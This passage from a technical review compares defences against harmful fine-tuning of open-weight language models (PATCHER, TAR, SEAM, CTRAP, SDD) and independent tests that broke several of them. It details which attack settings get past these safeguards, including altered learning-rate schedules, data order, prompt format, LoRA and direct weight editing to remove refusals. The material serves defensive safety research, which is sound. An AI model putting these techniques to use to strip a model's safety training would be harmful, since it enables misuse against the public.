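The BeaverTails result is impressive given that the attack changed all the weights. Plain safety training was the second-best method, ahead of three dedicated defences. But PATCHER's advantage shrinks as the attack data becomes less like the data in the simulation. With Toxic-DPO it is under five points, less than the 6.2-point standard deviation between repeated runs with plain training. After the same attack, PATCHER still lowered attack success on two other sets of requests by about 10 and 14 points.

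The size of the improvement also depends on which model judges the replies. Qwen3-Max is the judge for the main results, and only replies with the worst possible grade count as successful attacks. The next table shows attack success after the BeaverTails attack, averaged over three sets of harmful requests.

| Judge | Plain safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6% | 16.9% |
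| Kimi-K2.5 | 21.4% | 15.7% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 13.5% | 10.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.5% | 11.5% |

PATCHER reduces the number of successful attacks with every judge, by 59% with Qwen3-Max but by only 22% to 27% with the other four. A human grader agreed with Qwen3-Max on 74% to 81% of the replies it had marked as harmful, so its verdicts are reasonable but far from exact. The smaller improvement seems at least as credible as the headline 59%, since four judges gave similar results.

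PATCHER also helped larger models, though they ended up less safe than smaller ones. On AdvBench, attack success fell from 56.2% to 33.1% for Qwen3-4B and from 90.7% to 56.4% for Llama-3-8B.

An attacker can also depart from the simulated attack in other ways. PATCHER's developers tried several changes, again with Qwen3-Max as the judge.

| Attack on Qwen2.5-1.5B | Plain safety training | PATCHER |
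|---|---|---|
| Default | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) instead of GSM8K | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| RMSProp instead of AdamW | 55.7% | 44.9% |
| Twice the learning rate | 57.3% | 44.7% |
| Five times the learning rate | 79.9% | 64.4% |
| LoRA at five times the learning rate | 67.5% | 61.0% |
| DPO loss for the first half of the attack | 40.7% | 42.1% |

Every change to the default attack at least doubles the success rate against PATCHER. PATCHER protects best against the default attack, which uses the same optimiser and learning rate as the simulated attack and draws its harmful examples from the same collection. TAR showed the same pattern. An attacker who tried the settings in this table and kept the most effective one would succeed with about 64% of harmful requests. The developers suggest simulating more kinds of attacker, as Tamirisa and colleagues did for TAR. Storing δ would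 reduce the computation needed for each additional kind.

PATCHER's lead over plain training stayed about the same when its developers lengthened the attack on a fixed set of examples, but shrank when they gave the attacker more examples. They think larger datasets lead to more varied attack paths, which the stored changes cover less well.

### Attack length, reuse and the choice of α

The experiments on attack length support using long simulations. PATCHER gave little protection with 50-step simulated attacks and improved quickly as the developers increased the length to 300 steps, but the gains were small after that. One likely reason is that the simulated attack uses different data from the real one, so the two paths drift further apart the longer they run.

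Reusing δ saves computation but makes the defence weaker:

| Updates per stored attack | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.8% | 13.9% | 16.6% |
| 500 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 18.8% |
| 1,000 (default) | 18.2% | 18.1% | 26.5% |

Increasing the number of updates between simulated attacks from 200 to 500 barely changes attack success. Increasing it to 1,000 raises attack success by 6 to 8 points, so a developer with enough compute to run twice as many attacks, one every 500 updates, should probably do so.

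Raising α lowered attack success steadily and had little effect on how well the model learned GSM8K. At α = 1, however, the aligned model sometimes wrote incoherent text, which is unsurprising because the objective then trains only the attacked model, θ + δ, and nothing keeps the released model, θ, usable. At α = 0.5, the two models ended with nearly the same safe-response loss. PATCHER has no capability loss, so its developers could only check general ability with tests after fine-tuning. After an attack that mixed harmful examples with Alpaca, the PATCHER model scored 41.9% on MMLU, compared with 35.7% for the model with plain safety training.

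### Training time and memory

Both papers compare the cost of alignment across methods. They used different models and settings, so only figures from the same tests are comparable.

| Method | PATCHER tests: hours | Memory (GB) | AntiDote tests, Qwen-2.5-7B: hours | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain safety training | 1.00 | 35.0 | 0.36 | 49.3 |
| Vaccine | 1.33 | 35.5 | – | – |
| Booster | 3.32 | 54.3 | 1.86 | 57.9 |
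| RepNoise | – | – | 3.56 | 68.9 |
| TAR | 2.50 | 70.6 | 3.15 | 65.5 |
| AntiDote | – | – | 1.97 | 51.2 |
| PATCHER | 2.25 | 44.1 | – | – |
| PATCHER, parallel | 1.55 | 91.0 | – | – |

PATCHER takes just over twice as long as plain safety training and needs about a quarter more memory, mainly to hold δ. It is still faster than Booster, which simulates only one attack step, because Booster repeats that simulation for every update. The parallel version of PATCHER runs attack and defence on separate processors and lets the defender use a slightly outdated attack. Attacks on the resulting model succeeded at nearly the same rate on AdvBench (19.0%), but on BeaverTails their success rate rose from 18.1% to 26.1%.

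TAR made only 250 updates in its 2.50 hours, or one every 36 seconds, while PATCHER took about half a second per update, including each update's share of the time spent on attacks. A TAR run of 750 updates would take about three times as long as the table shows.

In its own tests, AntiDote takes about as long to run as Booster and uses less memory. On Gemma-3-12B it took 3.17 hours, while TAR took 5.35. The figures for Booster's time and memory on Qwen-2.5-7B, and for the memory used by plain training, are again identical to those Huang and colleagues reported for Llama-2-7B, so this comparison also needs independent confirmation.

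### Why TAR did worse than plain training

Although TAR simulates 64-step attacks, it left models far less safe than training that simulates none. Much of the gap probably comes from how PATCHER's developers ran TAR. They limited it to 250 updates, to match the computation of the other methods, and kept most of its published settings, but they tried eight settings for Vaccine and sixteen for Booster and chose the best for each.

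The starting model also matters, because TAR builds on a model's existing safety training for refusals and the Qwen model had none. Plain safety training gave the model 15,000 updates on refusals, while TAR's outer loss used at most 1,000 pairs of refusals and harmful answers, over 250 updates with batches of four. If the model had no separate refusal training before TAR, it may have had few refusals to protect. The learning rate is a less likely cause, since the test used a rate within the range of TAR's simulated attacks.

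The results for Llama-3-8B support this explanation. PATCHER's developers ran out of memory when they tried to train TAR on that model, so they attacked the version that Tamirisa and colleagues had released. Attacks succeeded less often against TAR than against plain safety training on AdvBench (80.8% compared with 90.7%) and HEx-PHI (76.2% compared with 91.3%), but more often on BeaverTails (64.8% compared with 48.3%). PATCHER did better than both on all three benchmarks, at 56.4%, 55.5% and 26.0% respectively, but its lead over TAR was much smaller than on the Qwen model.

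## Making harmful fine-tuning destroy the model's usefulness

Most of the defences so far try to keep harmful behaviour from returning, and any damage to the attacked model is a side effect. Three methods from 2025, SEAM, CTRAP and SDD, instead aim to make harmful fine-tuning destroy the model's usefulness. The idea goes back to Henderson and colleagues' "self-destructing models", although their method, MLAC, blocked a single task and left the rest of the model intact.

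### Two opposed gradients

An attack step down the harmful gradient g also changes the capability loss, to first order by

−η g_cᵀg = −η c ‖g‖‖g_c‖

where g_c is the capability gradient and c, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, is negative when they oppose each other.

The same step lowers the harmful loss by about η‖g‖², so the capability loss rises by −c‖g_c‖/‖g‖ for each unit the harmful loss falls. If c is −0.8 and g_c is half as long as g, that rise is 0.4. Lowering the harmful loss from 3 to 1 would then raise the capability loss by 0.8 and multiply the model's perplexity by 2.2. If the defender had first raised the harmful loss to 6, lowering it to 1 would raise the capability loss by 2 and multiply perplexity by 7.4.

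These figures assume that the gradients stay as they were at the start, which they can't do throughout a successful attack. Harmful answers are mostly ordinary prose, so a model that predicts them well must still be able to write English. At some point the two gradients have to stop opposing each other. The defence therefore has to damage the model before then, in a way that is hard to repair. How much usefulness the model loses also depends on the length of g_c, which tends to be small in a model that already does well on ordinary tasks.

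### SEAM: coupling the gradients

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, use the cosine itself as a loss. Their method, SEAM, minimises

L_unlearn(θ) + α L_s(θ) + β cos(g, g_c)

The last term trains the two gradients to oppose each other. L_unlearn raises the harmful loss, so the attack takes more steps and the coupling has longer to do damage. It acts on several layers, as in RepNoise, and a logarithm keeps it from growing too large. L_s is the safe-response loss on the same harmful requests, with refusals written by GPT-4o. The defaults are α = 1 and β = 0.01.

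SEAM uses its refusal term to preserve the model's general ability, which Wang and colleagues found worked better than an ordinary capability loss. They suggest that the refusal term stabilises the model's internal representation of harmful requests while L_unlearn disturbs it. Without the refusal term, the model's general ability fell almost to chance before any attack.

The cosine depends on gradients, so its own gradient contains second derivatives. Write ḡ and ḡ_c for the two gradients scaled to length 1, and let

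u = ḡ_c − cḡ and v = ḡ − cḡ_c

A small change in g alters its angle to g_c only to the extent that the change lies along u. The exact gradient of the cosine is therefore

Hu/‖g‖ + H_c v/‖g_c‖

where H and H_c are the Hessians of the harmful and capability losses. SEAM estimates each product from two ordinary gradients, a short distance ε apart:

Hu ≈ [g(θ + εu) − g(θ)]/ε

and likewise for H_c v. Booster gets the effect of a Hessian from a difference of gradients in the same way. Wang and colleagues prove that the error of the whole estimate is at most

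(ε/2)(J/‖g‖ + J_c/‖g_c‖) + O(ε²)

where J and J_c limit how fast the two Hessians change near θ. A smaller ε tightens the bound, but the difference between the gradients then becomes so small that rounding errors distort it. In their tests, 10⁻³ worked, while 10⁻⁶ and values from 10⁻² upwards either harmed the released model or weakened the self-destruction. The bound also loosens as ‖g_c‖ shrinks, so the estimate is least certain for a model that is already good at ordinary tasks. The coupling term roughly triples the training time.

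### What SEAM achieved

The main experiment trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for 500 updates, using 4,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails and 4,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The attack then fine-tuned it for 250 steps on 1,000 other harmful examples. Harmfulness in the table is a classifier's average score out of 100. Ability is average accuracy on MMLU and three other question sets, where about 25% is close to guessing. Results after attacks are averages of 20 runs.

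| Learning rate of the attack | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | Ability, undefended | Ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 5.0 | 5.0 | 51.6% | 50.8% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 47.3 | 2.6 | 51.7% | 47.9% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 77.5 | 3.1 | 50.6% | 42.7% |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 80.4 | 5.5 | 49.7% | 39.3% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 78.8 | 0.2 | 49.8% | 25.8% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 79.5 | 0.0 | 50.2% | 26.6% |

At the lower learning rates, the SEAM model loses some ability but stays safe. In the samples that Wang and colleagues print for 5 × 10⁻⁵, it still refuses in fluent English, which is anchoring. At 10⁻⁴, it writes strings of common words and punctuation. Such a model has hardly learned the harmful answers, so the harmful loss probably stayed high too. The attack seems to have ruined the model before it could lower the harmful loss at the expense of the other loss.

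The coupling term causes the collapse. Without it, the attacks left general ability almost unchanged. With β at 10⁻⁴, a hundredth of the default, the attack at learning rate 10⁻⁴ succeeded almost completely, producing a harmfulness of 67.5 and leaving ability at 47.3%. At β = 10⁻³ the same attack destroyed the model, and further increases in β made little difference. The choice of harmless data mattered much less, since the defence also worked with mathematics problems in place of Alpaca.

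Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 while its ability stays above 30%. They report that none of the attacks in their main comparison of settings achieved this, but three results elsewhere in the paper cross both lines:

| Model and attack | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | Ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, types of harm absent from SEAM's training, 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 27.1 | 11.7 | 49.7% |
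| Llama-3.2-3B, 10⁻⁴ | 77.4 | 17.5 | 40.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 78.0 | 12.6 | 35.5% |

All three are mild compared with what the same attacks did to undefended models. The ability that the released models lost before any attack is more of a concern. Llama-2 lost less than one percentage point, but Llama-3.1-8B fell from 61.5% to 55.2%. The two Qwen2.5 models that Wang and colleagues also tested lost 0.8 and 2.6 points.

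### CTRAP: a collapse one step away

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, start from the observation that unlearning wears off. They attacked Llama-2-7B models trained with RepNoise and with negative preference optimisation, and after about 400 steps the harmful loss was close to that of an undefended model. They attribute this to the model's general ability to learn, which both methods leave intact, so they target that ability instead. Their "collapse trap" minimises

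L_align(θ) + λ L_collapse(θ − α∇L_h(θ))

L_align is the ordinary loss on 5,000 refusals and 5,000 harmless conversations. The second term takes one simulated harmful step and measures how far the resulting model is from answering everything with a fixed token e:

L_collapse = average of −log p(e | preceding text), over ordinary dialogue

The token is "error", so a low collapse loss means that the model predicts "error" whatever text came before. The released model should converse normally, but after one step of harmful fine-tuning it should repeat "error" whatever the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues point out that Antibody's refusal term uses a similarly shifted model for the opposite purpose.

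CTRAP is closer to SEAM than the formulas suggest. For a small step, the collapse loss after the step is about

L_collapse(θ) − α gᵀ∇L_collapse(θ)

L_align keeps the first part high, because a model that responds normally rarely outputs "error". Training therefore has to make the gradients of the harmful and collapse losses point the same way. Because raising the probability of "error" lowers that of every other word, aligning these gradients also makes the harmful gradient point against the capability gradient.

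Yi and colleagues tested CTRAP against LoRA attacks at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, with 20 passes over purely harmful data. The table shows the share of replies from Gemma-2-9B that a moderation model judged unsafe.

| Harmful examples | Attack steps | Undefended | Booster | CTRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 7.1% | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| 300 | 600 | 43.8% | 47.1% | 2.5% |
| 500 | 1,000 | 65.5% | 66.9% | 11.3% |

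CTRAP outperforms Booster, which gives no protection here after 600 steps. But the rise in unsafe replies to 11.3% suggests that some harmful ability was returning, whereas a trap that deepened as the attack went on should keep them near zero. Averaged over five attack sizes, the share of unsafe replies fell from 34.2% to 10.4% on Llama-2-7B and from 22.4% to 1.5% on Qwen2-7B.

These scores don't show whether the model collapsed, since a model that still refused would also score low. There is less direct evidence of collapse. In one printed example, the attacked model begins a sentence and then repeats "error" many times. Yi and colleagues also plot the collapse loss during attacks and report that it rises when the trap takes effect. By their definition the loss should fall, so the plot may show a different quantity, and it's unclear what it confirms.

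The method's effectiveness depends on the length of the simulated step, α. In a test with 100 harmful examples, 2.2% of replies were unsafe at α = 0.1, compared with 12.2% at 0.01 and 10.5% at 1. Alignment with this method takes 2.8 times as long as ordinary safety training and needs 6.7 gigabytes more memory.

### SDD: good answers to the wrong question

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SDD*, fine-tune the model in the ordinary way on 8,000 harmful requests, each paired with a good answer to an unrelated question. A request for help with violence might be paired with instructions for making coffee. They use a similarity check to find and replace any answer that bears on the request. The method doesn't simulate an attack or compute a special gradient. The developer needs harmful requests but not harmful answers, which are the most hazardous part of the data that the other methods use.

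They argue that an attacker has to make harmful answers more probable than the model's current answers. If the current answers are good and fluent, making them less probable should damage the model's general ability to write good answers.

The argument is weakest in moving from one request to general ability. Fine-tuning on a harmful answer makes the model less likely to give the coffee instructions in reply to that harmful request, but not necessarily in reply to someone who asks about coffee. Moreover, the probability that falls in the derivation is that of an ideal model, which fine-tuning doesn't change. A separate theorem proves only that there are conditions under which harmful fine-tuning reduces general accuracy, for a simplified model with a linear classifier on top of selected features. It doesn't prove that SDD creates those conditions.

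The experimental evidence for SDD is stronger than the theory. Chen and colleagues repeated the tests of Qi and colleagues with 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples. With SDD, no reply from Llama-2-7B-Chat received the worst grade after any of these attacks, compared with 50% to 80% of replies without it. For the base model, Llama-2-7B, the share was 15% to 21% with SDD and 43% to 57% without it. They caution that a rate of zero doesn't mean every reply was harmless, because the rate counts only replies given the worst grade.

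Harmful fine-tuning reduced the protected chat model's general ability, as intended. Its MMLU score dropped from 47.0% to 29.3%, and its score on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, dropped from 33.0% to 13.8%. Both scores rose slightly after fine-tuning on ordinary conversations. The table doesn't include an undefended model after the same harmful attack, so it's unclear how much of the drop SDD caused. Wang and colleagues' undefended Llama-2 kept nearly all its ability after harmful fine-tuning, which suggests that SDD caused much of the drop, but their attack used different data.

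A model that answers a dangerous question with something irrelevant, such as a recipe, may also confuse people who use it unmodified. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a variant that first refuses and then gives the irrelevant answer. This variant resisted attacks about as well as the original.

### Which part of the attack each method models

| Method | What it models of the future attack | What it trains the model to do |
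|---|---|---|
| SEAM | The direction of the harmful gradient | Lose general ability along that direction |
| CTRAP | The model after one harmful step | Answer ordinary dialogue with "error" |
| SDD | The answers that the attack must displace | Give fluent, irrelevant replies to harmful requests |

Zloczower and colleagues group CTRAP with defences that look ahead to a simulated attack, such as TAR. They put SEAM and SDD in a separate class of defences, which make a model worse at harmless tasks as it gets better at harmful ones. None of CTRAP, SEAM and SDD simulates more than the first step of an attack, whereas TAR simulates 64.

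### Adding ordinary data to preserve ability

An attacker who wants a useful model has reason to train on ordinary examples as well, and in theory this should help. Unless c is exactly −1, some direction lowers the harmful loss without changing the capability loss, to first order. At the same learning rate, the harmful loss falls at most 1 − c² times as fast in such a direction, or 36% as fast when c is −0.8. Coupling would then slow the attack without forcing the attacker to give up the model's capability.

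Wang and colleagues tried two versions of this attack at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. In the first, 20% of the data was harmful and the rest came from Alpaca. Harmfulness reached 76.6 in the undefended model and 9.5 in the SEAM model, whose ability stayed at 50.8%. They describe a gradual loss of ability as the harmful share grows, but the scores stay between 50.7% and 52.6%. The SEAM model stayed safe without losing its ability, so something other than self-destruction protected it, most likely the refusal and unlearning terms.

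In the second version, the attack added a loss on ordinary data, with a weight of up to 0.2, to the harmful loss. As the weight increased, the SEAM model's harmfulness rose from 3.1 to 9.4 and its ability from 42.7% to 44.6%. Both changes favour the attacker, and even the largest weight was small. Wang and colleagues leave attacks designed to preserve ability to future research.

The figures also need checking. As the amount of ordinary data changes, SEAM's last four harmfulness scores are 5.5, 5.5, 9.1 and 9.5 in the first experiment and 5.5, 5.5, 9.1 and 9.4 in the second. The two experiments use different attacks, which would rarely produce such similar scores.

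CTRAP worked well when harmful examples were mixed with ordinary fine-tuning data. When 5% to 25% of the examples in sentiment-classification data were harmful, an average of 2.1% of Gemma-2-9B's replies were unsafe with CTRAP, compared with 16.2% without a defence. On Llama-2-7B, however, Booster did slightly better than CTRAP, with 3.1% of replies unsafe compared with 3.6%.

### Whether the coupling lasts

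SEAM trains the gradients to oppose each other at the weights the developer releases, and nothing enforces this once the weights move. After one attack step, the product g_cᵀg changes by about

−η (gᵀH_c g + g_cᵀHg)

The first term strengthens the opposition if the capability loss curves upward, because the gradient of that loss grows as the attack increases it. The second term usually weakens the opposition, because the harmful gradient shrinks as the attack approaches a minimum. The formula therefore doesn't determine whether the coupling fades.

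Wang and colleagues' longer attacks are more informative. The third column is the peak learning rate times the number of steps, a rough measure of how far AdamW can move each weight.

| Learning rate | Steps | Rate × steps | Harmfulness | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 2,500 | 0.0025 | 6.3 | 45.5% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,500 | 0.0125 | 9.7 | 40.5% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 12,500 | 0.0125 | 9.9 | 39.2% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 50,000 | 0.05 | 0.0 | 25.7% |
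| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,500 | 0.0625 | 0.0 | 25.7% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 50,000 | 0.25 | 0.0 | 25.0% |

Ability depends much more on the product of learning rate and number of steps than on either alone. The 250-step attacks fit this pattern, with ability at 42.7% after a product of 0.0125 and 25.8% after 0.025. An attacker who trains slowly thus seems to reach the same collapse later. This is better evidence of durability than most of the other defences have. But at low learning rates, with products between 0.0125 and 0.05, harmfulness had climbed almost to 10 while the model was still fairly capable. An attacker could stop in that range, and the results cover only the end of each run.

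The model's ability still fell to about 25% at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵ when the attacker also tried to reverse the coupling. LoRA attacks reduced ability much less, leaving it between 43.6% and 48.6%, with harmfulness between 5.1 and 8.6.

SEAM gives almost no protection against weight changes that don't follow a gradient. Wang and colleagues edited the weights directly, using a known method for removing refusals, and the attack succeeded on 98% of harmful requests, compared with 99% for the original model. Training on 500 more varied refusals, again a form of anchoring, reduced this to 36%. Longer attacks by Zloczower and colleagues made models defended with CTRAP or SDD more harmful, but they did not attack SEAM.

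### Harmless users who trigger the collapse

A self-destruction defence is triggered by the fine-tuning data, regardless of the user's purpose. A company that fine-tunes a model on customer messages may include threats or abuse without noticing, and a researcher may include them to study them. If some harmful text is enough to ruin the model, both lose their work.

Fine-tuning on plainly harmless data seems to leave the model useful. After fine-tuning on four ordinary tasks, the SEAM model scored between 1.5 points below and 3.3 points above the original model, and it did slightly better on medical and legal questions. On average across sentiment analysis, news classification and school mathematics, CTRAP matched ordinary safety training to within a percentage point. But few of these tasks use text that resembles what triggers the defence.

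Wang and colleagues ran a more relevant test with 2,000 requests that sound dangerous but are harmless. The SEAM model's ability rose from 50.8% to 52.4%, and it wrongly refused 8% of safe requests afterwards, down from 16%. But they used LoRA, which didn't make the model collapse even on purely harmful data, so the test provides little evidence about what happens when users train all the weights.

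The experiment with 20% harmful data is more reassuring, because the SEAM model kept its full ability. But an attacker who adds ordinary data and an innocent user whose data contains some harmful text may submit the same mixture, and the defence must treat them alike. If the mixture destroys the model, the innocent user suffers; otherwise, the defence has to rely on the model continuing to refuse. Yi and colleagues report that mixed data activates CTRAP, but more slowly than purely harmful data, so a customer of a fine-tuning service could get a partly degraded model without knowing why.

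Repairing a collapsed model doesn't look practical. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a collapsed SEAM model on 10,000 examples for 50 passes, and its ability rose from 24.5% to at most 25.8%. Anyone who downloaded the weights can go back to the original file, but they would have to find and remove the harmful text before training again.

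## What independent and longer tests found

Developers usually tested these defences against attacks they had chosen themselves. When other researchers repeated some of those attacks, ran them for longer, and searched for stronger ones, much of the reported protection failed.

### Repeating the tests of RepNoise and TAR

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined RepNoise and TAR's biosecurity safeguard. Xiangyu Qi had led the ten-example experiments of 2023, and his co-author Peter Henderson had proposed task blocking, so the group had no obvious reason to want such defences to fail. The paper's first version appeared in December 2024, when TAR's developers still claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The group attacked the weights the two teams had released, using only fine-tuning, and mostly stayed within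 the settings those teams claimed their defences could withstand. Small changes to the tests overturned several of the original conclusions.

| What changed | RepNoise | TAR, biology questions in WMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the attacker's data | At two of three learning rates, the worst of five runs was almost as harmful as the undefended model | The best of five runs passed 60% in each of three attacks |
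| Training software | Attacks consistently reached the undefended model's level | Attacks were generally more successful and less variable |
| Learning-rate schedule | – | An attack that had sometimes failed now succeeded consistently |
| Prompt format, without fine-tuning | – | The first released version rose from about 25% to over 45% |
| Harmless training data | 100 examples restored much of the harmful compliance | Accuracy largely recovered |

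The original RepNoise tests presented the attacker's examples in a fixed order and always generated the most probable token, so each attack could have only one outcome. Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran every attack five times. For both RepNoise and TAR, the published figures fell within the range of the new results. The original results were therefore real, but testing one order of the data could not show how often a defence would fail. TAR's developers had reported accuracy near chance after two of the three attacks and about 45% after the third.

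An attacker can run an attack five times and keep the most harmful model, using at most five times the compute. The worst run is therefore the right test of a security claim. The average is more useful to a developer worried about customers accidentally weakening the safeguard.

The software change replaced each team's own training code with a widely used public library. RepNoise's code had computed the attacker's loss on every token, including the request and the padding that brings short examples up to a common length, so part of the attack's training went into predicting padding. Qi and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the training code alone, but their technical notes show that the two set-ups also generated the model's answers differently, which may explain part of the difference.

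They also found that about 75% of the test examples in RepNoise's data appeared in the data for defence training and for the attack. Both the defender and the attacker could therefore train on test examples, so it is hard to tell which side the overlap favoured. In their main experiments they kept the overlap so that their results would be comparable with the original ones.

### Steep at the start

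The schedule result is the most informative about how TAR works. Qi and colleagues plotted the harmful loss during attacks that TAR often withstood and found that it jumped within the first few training steps. The gradients at that point were extremely large, and the researchers suspect that they produce updates big enough to break the model. When the schedule began with smaller step sizes, the jump largely disappeared and the loss fell smoothly towards zero.

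This is hard to reconcile with a harmful loss that is flat at a high value, which is how TAR's developers describe their aim. A very large gradient means that the loss is steep at the released weights, at least in some directions. The plateau that the developers measured may instead lie where the first oversized steps take the model, which would also explain why learning rates below the simulated range defeat TAR. If so, TAR resembles SpecDef, which also works by making training unstable, although TAR's developers did not intend this.

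A defence of this kind depends on the attacker not noticing the instability. Anyone who trains neural networks would recognise a sudden jump in the loss as a sign that the steps are too large. Qi and colleagues recommend designing attacks around how each defence works, since a fixed list of settings may miss the one that defeats it.

### Knowledge that the defence had not removed

WMDP's standard scoring compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D. The first released version of TAR scored at chance by this measure. With the same weights but a different prompt format, it mostly wrote free text, from which both GPT-4o and human readers could extract correct answers to more than 45% of the questions. Some safeguards therefore fail without any further training, and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that tests limited to harmful fine-tuning give an incomplete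 picture of tamper resistance.

TAR's developers later released a second version, which no longer showed this jump in accuracy. But Qi and colleagues found that it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions. Tests broader than the original evaluation also showed that TAR lost more general ability, and it complied with some harmful requests that the original Llama model refused.

The experiments with harmless data test the stronger claim that the defence removes harmful information. If a model has lost that information, training it on text that doesn't contain it should not bring it back. A model defended with RepNoise failed this test after training on 100 harmless examples, which suggests that it had kept the information and only stopped using it.

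The inference is less certain for TAR. Qi and colleagues trained the model on the text that TAR's own procedure was meant to leave intact, and accuracy on the biology questions largely returned. If that text contained anything relevant to the questions, this result doesn't show that the knowledge had survived. TAR's developers had already found restricted material in another of their supposedly harmless collections, so this one may contain some too. Their own experiment with economics texts restored almost none of the accuracy, but it used a much lower learning rate, so it doesn't settle the question.

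### What TAR's developers corrected

In the revised version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues trace two of these findings to faults in their work. The harmless instructions they had used to preserve TAR's general ability contained a significant amount of restricted material, so they had trained the model to retain some of the knowledge they wanted to remove. After they cleaned the data and retrained the models with the same method and settings, the models were no longer vulnerable to a change of prompt format.

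The other fault was in the software that distributes training data across several processors. It ignored the random seeds they had chosen and used a default seed. As a result, their test attacks used only data orders that had also occurred during TAR's adversarial training. With the fault corrected, resistance was consistent for 500 steps but varied from run to run after that.

Tamirisa and colleagues now claim resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps instead of thousands. Five hundred steps is still about eight times the length of the simulated attack, so the corrected evidence supports some generalisation beyond training, but mainly to attacks that resemble the simulated ones. In their revised results, several 500-step attacks, including LoRA, restored most of the knowledge.

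The corrections also don't invalidate the schedule result. Qi and colleagues ran that attack for 1,000 steps, so its success doesn't directly contradict a claim about 500. But the large initial gradients explain why gentler early steps should make the attack reliable, and the account of the two faults doesn't.

TAR's first release reported an average over 28 attacks. Twenty fine-tuned the model on the same biology data with different settings, and only two used LoRA, which had already defeated the safeguard in the developers' own tests. Qi and colleagues object that this kind of average gives the least weight to the attack that works best. They ask developers to report the worst result over several seeds, use well-tested training software, and limit their claims to the attacks they have searched thoroughly.

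### Three passes through the same harmful data

In May 2026, Zloczower and colleagues examined what happens when a defence resists the attack it was tested on but the attacker keeps going. They applied six defences (Vaccine, VAA, sharpness-aware unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to each of four models (Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β). They then attacked every defended model at three learning rates, for 72 runs in total, and attacked the undefended models in the same way.

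Each attack ran for 3,375 LoRA steps, which is three passes over 9,000 harmful examples. At 21 points during the attack, Zloczower and colleagues measured the StrongREJECT score on 1,000 unseen harmful requests and general ability on 600 questions from four tests. They plotted both measures over the whole attack and called the plots cost curves.

All 72 defended models were more harmful at the end than at release. Their StrongREJECT scores rose by 0.372 on average, with individual rises between 0.022 and 0.520. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model, so the defences made practically no difference. Outcomes varied more in other settings. The following runs all used the highest learning rate.

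| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2 | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3 | Peak of 0.363, ending at 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

The Vaccine run is the worst outcome for a defender, because the attacker ended up with a model both more harmful and more capable than the one released. With CTRAP, the model's ability fell by seven points, much less than the collapse CTRAP was designed to cause. VAA came closer to making Qwen3 self-destruct, with ability falling at every learning rate, even though VAA is an anchoring method.

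Zephyr defended with VAA is the only clear exception to the general failure. It stayed safe at all three learning rates, but the defence had already removed much of its ability, and a 600-question test can't show how useful its remaining ability would be. Zloczower and colleagues also point out that an attack longer than three passes might still succeed.

The score rose in all 72 runs, but that count includes rises as small as 0.022. The average rise and the comparison with undefended models are stronger evidence. Although Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack with only one random seed, chance is very unlikely to produce an average rise of 0.372 over so many runs.

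It is less clear that the length of training was responsible. In most of the runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same range of training as in the undefended model. Each step of that pass brings new examples, so the effect of longer training can't be separated from the effect of more data. The timing also fits poorly with the conclusion that most of these defences delay an attack, because any delay in those runs was small. Fifteen of the 21 measurements were taken while the learning rate was still rising, so the curves can't show how little training a short attack would need.

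The study varied the learning rate and the model but used only one attack design, LoRA fine-tuning on purely harmful examples from a single collection. Vaccine and Booster were designed for fine-tuning services, where most of a customer's data is harmless, so their failure here doesn't contradict their original results. Zloczower and colleagues also rebuilt the defended models. They chose the settings for four of the methods using a test that combined harmfulness and ability, and they adapted sharpness-aware unlearning themselves.

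The 72 runs included neither TAR nor MLAC, which is their most important gap. Booster and CTRAP, the two tested methods that simulate fine-tuning during alignment, use only one simulated step. The runs therefore provide little evidence about whether simulating a longer attack would make the protection last longer.

### Four loss templates and a finite attacker

Zloczower and colleagues offer a general explanation for these failures. They reviewed fifteen defences and reduced their objectives to four templates. Each template starts from an ordinary alignment loss, L_align = L_s + L_c, where L_s is the safe-response loss and L_c is the capability loss.

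| Template | Objective | What it covers of a future attack | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust region | max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ), plus λL_c(θ) | Changes to weights or activations within a chosen set Δ | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, sharpness-aware unlearning, AntiDote, LoX |
| Information removal | L_align(θ) − βL_h(θ) + αR_purge(θ) | The activations of the released model | RepNoise |
| Look-ahead | L_align(θ) + λR(θ′) | The steps of a simulated attack that ends at θ′ | MLAC, TAR, Booster, Antibody, CTRAP |
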